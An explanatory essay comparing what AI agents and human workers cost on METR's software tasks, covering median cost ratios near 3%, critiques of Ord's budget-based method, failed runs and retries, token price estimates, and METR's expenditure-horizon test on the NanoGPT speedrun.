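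A higher rate at the saturation point therefore does not necessarily leave a buyer worse off, because the buyer can use the new model for the tasks it does cheaply and pay a human for the rest.

### Cost ratios of about 3%

A 2026 forum study, which credits Greenblatt for its ideas, compared the costs of individual runs. It used METR's public data, which include the tokens used in each run and the human cost of each task. For each model, it calculated the median cost ratio of successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon.

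The current leading models cost roughly 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend from one model to the next, even as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. On tasks at the 80% horizon, which are shorter and which models usually complete, the ratio of AI to human cost also stayed below 1 and did not trend upward, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive there.

The study then asked how long a task could be if the model had to complete it within a spending cap. It fitted one curve to the chance of passing at each task length and another to the chance that a successful run would cost less than the cap:

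P(pass within the cap) = P(pass) × P(cost below cap, given a pass)

A model's affordable horizon is the longest task for which its pass rate, multiplied by the share of passes that cost less than the cap, is at least 50%. If a model passes 60% of two-hour tasks, and 90% of those passes cost less than the cap, the product is 54%, so two hours is within its horizon. The caps ranged from a quarter of human cost down to a thirty-second, which is $3.75 for an hour of work at $120. With each of these caps, and with no cap at all, horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months from 2024 onwards, a 12- to 16-fold increase each year.

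Some models do not qualify under the tightest caps, so the trends under those caps are based on fewer data points. Still, if rising cost ratios had driven the progress, the horizons should have grown much more slowly under a tight cap.

### Why Ord's method gives higher costs

The same study argues that Ord's method overstates hourly costs because it divides a maximum budget by a typical task length. METR finds a model's horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success, by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of every length. Successes on long tasks raise the whole curve and so lengthen the horizon. The budget needed to reach a 1.6-hour horizon may therefore have to cover some tasks that take a human four hours.

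Suppose running a model costs exactly $4 for each hour a task would take a human. A cap that allows four-hour tasks must be at least $16. Dividing $16 by the 1.6-hour horizon gives $10 an hour, two and a half times the model's actual cost. Costs also vary among tasks of the same length, and the cap has to be high enough to cover the expensive successes. In the study's data, GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of more than $10.

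The study applied a version of Ord's method to several models and got rates of $5 to $59 an hour, 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near each model's horizon. Because the error varies so much between models, the method itself could easily produce a rising trend in Ord's data.

The 9 to 64 range does not apply directly to Ord's published rates, because the study used newer data and took the budget at which each model reached 95% of its full horizon rather than locating Ord's saturation points. One method also measures a cap, which is what a buyer must be prepared to spend on any one task, while the other measures the median cost of a successful task, which is closer to what users pay provided that failures are also cheap.

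### Failed runs, estimated prices and human times

The study's most important omission is failed runs. It argues that a company can cap spending, keep most of the successes and still save money. Including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures were also expensive, and changed the others little. But that median is still based on the cost per attempt. At a 50% horizon, the cost per success is twice as high, so a 3% ratio becomes 6%.

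Checking the work and redoing the failures can cost far more than running the model. Suppose two tasks would each take an engineer 90 minutes, or $360 in total. GPT-5 completes one for $1.29 and fails the other after using $10 of inference. The engineer spends ten minutes checking each result, which costs $40, and then does the failed task for $180. The total is about $231, or 64% of the cost without AI, and inference accounts for only 5% of it. In this example, a higher success rate or faster checking would increase the saving much more than free inference would.

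Running the model again may not fix the failures either, because repeated attempts can help only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Retrying becomes less practical as tasks get longer than the horizon. One participant in the discussion of Ord's work modelled an agent whose chance of success halves with every additional horizon of task length. A study by Gus Hamilton, which Ord thinks is probably right, suggests a slower decline. The table assumes independent attempts that each cost 3% of the human price, with a free and perfect checker:

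| Task length | Attempts per success, steady halving | Cost ratio | Attempts per success, slower decline | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 2 | 6% | 2 | 6% |
| 5 horizons | 32 | 96% | 6 | 19% |
| 10 horizons | 1,024 | 3,072% | 16 | 47% |

With steady halving, the human becomes cheaper at about five horizons, and cutting the price of inference in half raises that threshold by only one horizon. With the slower decline, the threshold is about 15 horizons. If a human has to check every attempt, both thresholds are much lower.

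Selection also affects the comparison between short and long tasks. In the study's successful runs, cost ratios fell as tasks got longer, but models probably succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap for them. METR's token limits would have a similar effect, because any run that needed more tokens than the limit could not succeed and was therefore left out.

The study's prices are also estimates. METR's data give a total token count for each run without separating input from output, so the study used the simple average of the input and output prices. Coding agents often read far more than they write. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the study's source listed $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, an average of $18, but Anthropic charged $3 and $15. If 95% of the tokens were input, Anthropic's prices would average $3.60, a fifth of the study's figure. Such an overestimate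 would make the models look more expensive than they were. However, the estimates fitted the few runs with recorded costs reasonably well.

Differences in scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, could bias the results in either direction. A scaffold that handles a long history badly can make a long task expensive even for an efficient model. METR has used several scaffolds, and the study found no data that held the scaffold constant. However, the scaffolds' effects would have to differ many-fold between old and new models to hide a strong upward trend.

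The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. METR warns that its human times are probably too long for experts who already know the project, since the people it hired came to each task without that background. This makes AI look cheaper than it would next to an experienced employee. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If human costs were also wrong by a factor of 2.3, a 3% ratio could be anywhere from 1.3% to 6.9%.

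Most of these problems affect the level of the cost ratio more than its trend. That level would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 for models to cost as much as humans on the tasks they complete. For METR's software tasks, the study is better evidence of what users pay than Ord's curves are. Ord may still be right that the last part of each model's horizon is expensive to reach.

### When more money keeps buying better results

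Most of METR's standard tasks end in a pass or a fail. But some work can always be improved, and a model may be cheaper than a human for the first improvements and more expensive for later ones. METR (2026) defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which humans become better value, and measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

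Based on interviews with two frequent contributors, a 1% improvement appears to take about 16 hours of work, which METR values at roughly $2,500. Six agents then tried to improve the record from March 2026. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

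Each agent could spend up to $10,000. By METR's estimate, that would buy about a 4% improvement from human contributors. If Opus 4.8 spent the whole amount, its 1.5% improvement cost about 2.7 times what humans would have charged. Running the agent twice would not necessarily double the gain, because an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement may find the same ones again.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a cost ratio based on tokens alone would leave out most of the spending. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and that a better one would cut costs considerably, but would probably not raise the largest gain. The test did not include newer models, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or people working with AI.

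### Longer horizons in 2026

Time horizons have grown much longer since Ord's analysis. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on this collection were unreliable.

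In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The expenditure horizons from July may therefore be too low for the newest models, though the NanoGPT record was a harder target than most benchmark tasks because people had already spent a long time improving it.

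At $120 an hour, a human would cost $1,440 for a 12-hour task. If a successful AI run costs 3% of that, it costs about $43. At the same 3%, a task at the limit of a model with a one-hour horizon would cost $3.60. The cost per task would have grown 12-fold as the horizon rose from one hour to 12, but AI would still cost 3% as much as human work.
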